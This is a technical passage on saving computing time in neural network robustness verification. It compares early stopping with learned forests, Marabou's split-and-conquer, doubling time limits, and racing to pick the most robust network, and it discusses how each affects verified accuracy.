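The Conv Small result may be an artifact of how the method was tested. Kaulen and colleagues divided the queries into five groups and tested each group with forests trained on the other four. Only one of the 980 queries had gone unsolved, so the forests tested on its group were trained without any timeouts. The published accuracy of 82% and false alarm rate of 20% are averages over the groups, and both are consistent with the method making no errors in four groups and stopping all 11 running queries in the other, 10 of them solvable. Forests trained only on solved queries shouldn't predict timeouts at all, so the mistaken stops may come from a software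 fault.

An alternative to early stopping is a shorter time limit for every query. On Marabou, a 10-second limit would have given α,β-CROWN between 178 and 182 answers in roughly 1.1 GPU hours. Early stopping at the 50% threshold produced 188 in about the same GPU time, so using the forests gained 6 to 10 answers.

Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs instead of stopping live ones. They trained separate forests for each verifier and benchmark. The training queries have to run to the full time limit, and the reported hours leave out that time. On CIFAR-100, running 400 queries in full and applying early stopping only to the other 100 would take about 20.8 hours, a saving of 16% rather than 80%. The method is therefore worthwhile for someone with thousands more queries of the same kind. The experiments don't show whether forests trained on one network would work on another.

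### Dividing a query that times out

Early stopping gives up on a hard query. Split-and-conquer, a method in the verifier Marabou, breaks it into smaller ones. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe the steps:

1. Divide the query into parts, and put them in a queue with the same short time limit.
2. Run the verifier on each part. If it finds a counterexample, the whole query is finished.
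3. If a part times out, divide it into four and put these back in the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long.
4. When the queue is empty, the property holds.

Every timed-out run is wasted, because the verifier then splits the query into smaller parts and starts afresh on each. Wu and colleagues prove that, with four-way splits and at least four parts at the start, fewer than a quarter of runs can time out when the property holds. This limits the number of wasted runs but not the time they take. If one part times out after 30 seconds and the four smaller parts it is split into finish in a second each, only one run in five is wasted, but it takes 30 of the 34 seconds.

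The method also depends on splits producing parts that are easier than the original query. If every part times out, each round uses six times as much computing time as the one before, because it has four times as many parts and the time limits are 1.5 times as long. Wu and colleagues found that many splits leave at least one part about as hard as the original query. They therefore prefer to split on neurons whose input range is nearly symmetric around zero, since the "on" and "off" cases are then more likely to be equally hard.

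The experiment tested several versions on 680 queries with a one-hour limit. The version in the last column adds a rule for which case to try first and a preprocessing step that settles some neurons in advance. TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

| Networks | Queries | No splitting, 1 core | Splitting inputs, 8 cores | Splitting neurons, 8 cores | Full version, 8 cores |
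|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 |
| MNIST | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 |
| Total solved | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 |

Splitting the input ranges worked well on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. On the image networks, which have between 128 and 2,048 inputs, splitting solved fewer queries with eight cores than the plain verifier did with one. Halving the range of one pixel leaves almost all the neurons as unstable as before.

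The speed-ups are also smaller than they look for someone with a fixed budget. On ACAS Xu queries with counterexamples, input splitting cut the average time per solved query from 431 seconds to 109, but used about twice the processor time if all eight cores were busy. A user with hundreds of queries can instead keep the cores busy by running eight queries at once. Split-and-conquer is more useful when only a few hard queries remain or someone needs one answer quickly. In a cloud experiment on five hard ACAS Xu queries, running time fell proportionally as Wu and colleagues added workers, up to more than a hundred.

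These results are now mostly of historical interest. Marabou 2.0 kept split-and-conquer, but according to Wu and colleagues, its default is to split inputs only when there are ten or fewer inputs. Marabou wasn't among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition. The leading verifiers there process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

Later work addresses the weaknesses of the 2020 version. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar scheme that halves an input range after a timeout and gives each half a longer limit, but reuses what the verifier learned from the run that timed out. To choose better splits, Davis, Zhou and colleagues added lookahead, which examines the effect of candidate splits before committing to one (*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). They report solving up to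 57% more queries across Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

### Raising the limit in rounds

A user can apply the same idea to a whole set of queries without changing the verifier. The user runs every query with a limit of 1 second, reruns the unsolved ones with 2 seconds, then 4, and so on until the budget runs out.

Suppose a query needs $x$ seconds, with $x$ greater than 1 and between $2^{k-1}$ and $2^k$. It fails in the rounds with limits $1, 2, \dots, 2^{k-1}$ and succeeds in the next, so its total cost is

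$$(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-1}) + x = 2^k - 1 + x < 3x,$$

because $2^k$ is less than $2x$. A query that needs exactly 1 second finishes in the first round. A query that needs 100 seconds costs 227 in total. The user never has to guess which queries are hard, and no query can use up the budget before the others have had a turn.

To compare this with a single time limit for all queries, suppose running times follow the earlier power law, with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum of 1 second. The total budget is about 53 hours for 10,000 images, an average of 19 seconds per query, and the verifier takes the queries in random order.

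| Plan | Share of queries solved |
|---|---|
| One limit of 10 s | 68%, with most of the budget unspent |
| One limit of 100 s | 90% |
| One limit of 1,000 s | 30% |
| One limit of 10,000 s | 9% |
| Doubling, starting afresh each round | 80% |
| Doubling, continuing from the previous round | 90% |

The best single time limit beats doubling the limit and restarting unfinished queries from scratch, but finding it requires knowing the distribution of running times. If the limit is ten times too long, the budget runs out before the verifier reaches a third of the queries.

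Continuing from the previous round avoids repeating work. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that can do something similar: when it times out, it saves the cases it hasn't closed, and later calls start from them. This usually saves a lot of time, but it can slow the verifier down if the list of saved cases grows too long.

The first limit should be well above the time a verifier needs to load the network. For VeriNet on Cifar Bias Field, rounds of 1 and 2 seconds would have produced no results. Starting at 10 seconds preserves the guarantee for every query that needs at least that long.

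After each round, the user can divide the hours it took by the number of new answers to decide whether to run another. On a benchmark like Marabou, further rounds would soon add very few answers.

If the aim is to estimate a network's verified accuracy, the budget could also be used to test more images. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) presents a procedure for a similar choice in tuning a solver's settings, which balances sampling error against the error from stopped runs to decide when to double the time limit. The standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has a verified accuracy of 66% and timeouts on 6.6% of images. With a random sample of 100 images, the sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way, so more images would help most. With 10,000 images, it falls to about 0.9 points, and the timeouts become the larger source of uncertainty.

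### Dropping weak networks early

Often the user wants only the most robust of several networks and doesn't need an exact figure for the others. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) present a racing method for this case in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*. The verifier checks one image at a time on every remaining network, and after each image the method keeps only the networks with the most proofs so far, so a single failure can eliminate a network.

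In random order, this is too harsh. Suppose two networks are provably robust on 70% and 60% of images, independently of each other. The first image on which the results differ decides the race, and the better network wins with probability

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.61.$$

König and colleagues sort the images separately for each network, starting with those that have the smallest gap between the network's two highest scores. These images are probably close to a decision boundary, so a network that passes the test on them is likely to pass it on the rest.

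They tested racing on the first 100 test images with a limit of one hour per query. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives the total times:

| Candidates | Verify everything | Race with sorted images | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 MNIST networks | 1,381 hours | 12.8 hours | 108 times |
| 27 CIFAR-10 networks | 558 hours | 13.2 hours | 42 times |

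Racing with sorted images chose the best network in both sets, while racing in random order always ended with a worse one on CIFAR-10. These choices were fairly easy, though, because the verifier proved no images robust for 12 of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks, which were eliminated as soon as a rival had one proof. Some MNIST networks were robust on every image, so they could not lose. A race between ten versions of the same training method would probably save less time and make more mistakes.

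A timeout also counts against a network in the race exactly as a counterexample does, so a single timeout can eliminate it.

### Effects on verified accuracy

Stopping a query early can lower the proven share but can't make a proof wrong, because the method records the stopped query as "unknown" and doesn't change completed proofs. Verified accuracy is therefore still a valid lower bound, but its gap to the upper bound widens. At the 50% threshold, α,β-CROWN proved or refuted 18 fewer of the 500 CIFAR-100 queries, which lowers the proven share by at most 3.6 percentage points.

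Split-and-conquer can raise the proven share by finishing queries that would otherwise time out. But a query split into 1,000 parts still counts as unproven if one part is unfinished. Doubling the time limit each round gives the same verified accuracy as a single run at the final limit, if every unfinished query is run in the last round and the verifier behaves the same way each time. If the budget runs out partway through a round, verified accuracy will be lower.

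Racing doesn't change the individual proofs, but it gives results on all the images only for networks that aren't eliminated. An eliminated network's partial score comes from a few images chosen for their difficulty, so it isn't an estimate of that network's verified accuracy.

Early stopping, like timeouts, can distort comparisons between networks. This happens if one network's forests stop more solvable queries than another's. Researchers who use early stopping should report stopped runs separately from timeouts, and rerun both networks without it when the difference between their results is small.

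The stopped runs are also unsuitable for estimating a tail index. The formula for censored data assumes that a query stopped at 20 seconds resembles the others still running at that point, but the forests stop the queries predicted to run longest. Treating these runs as ordinary censored times would make the tail look lighter than it is.
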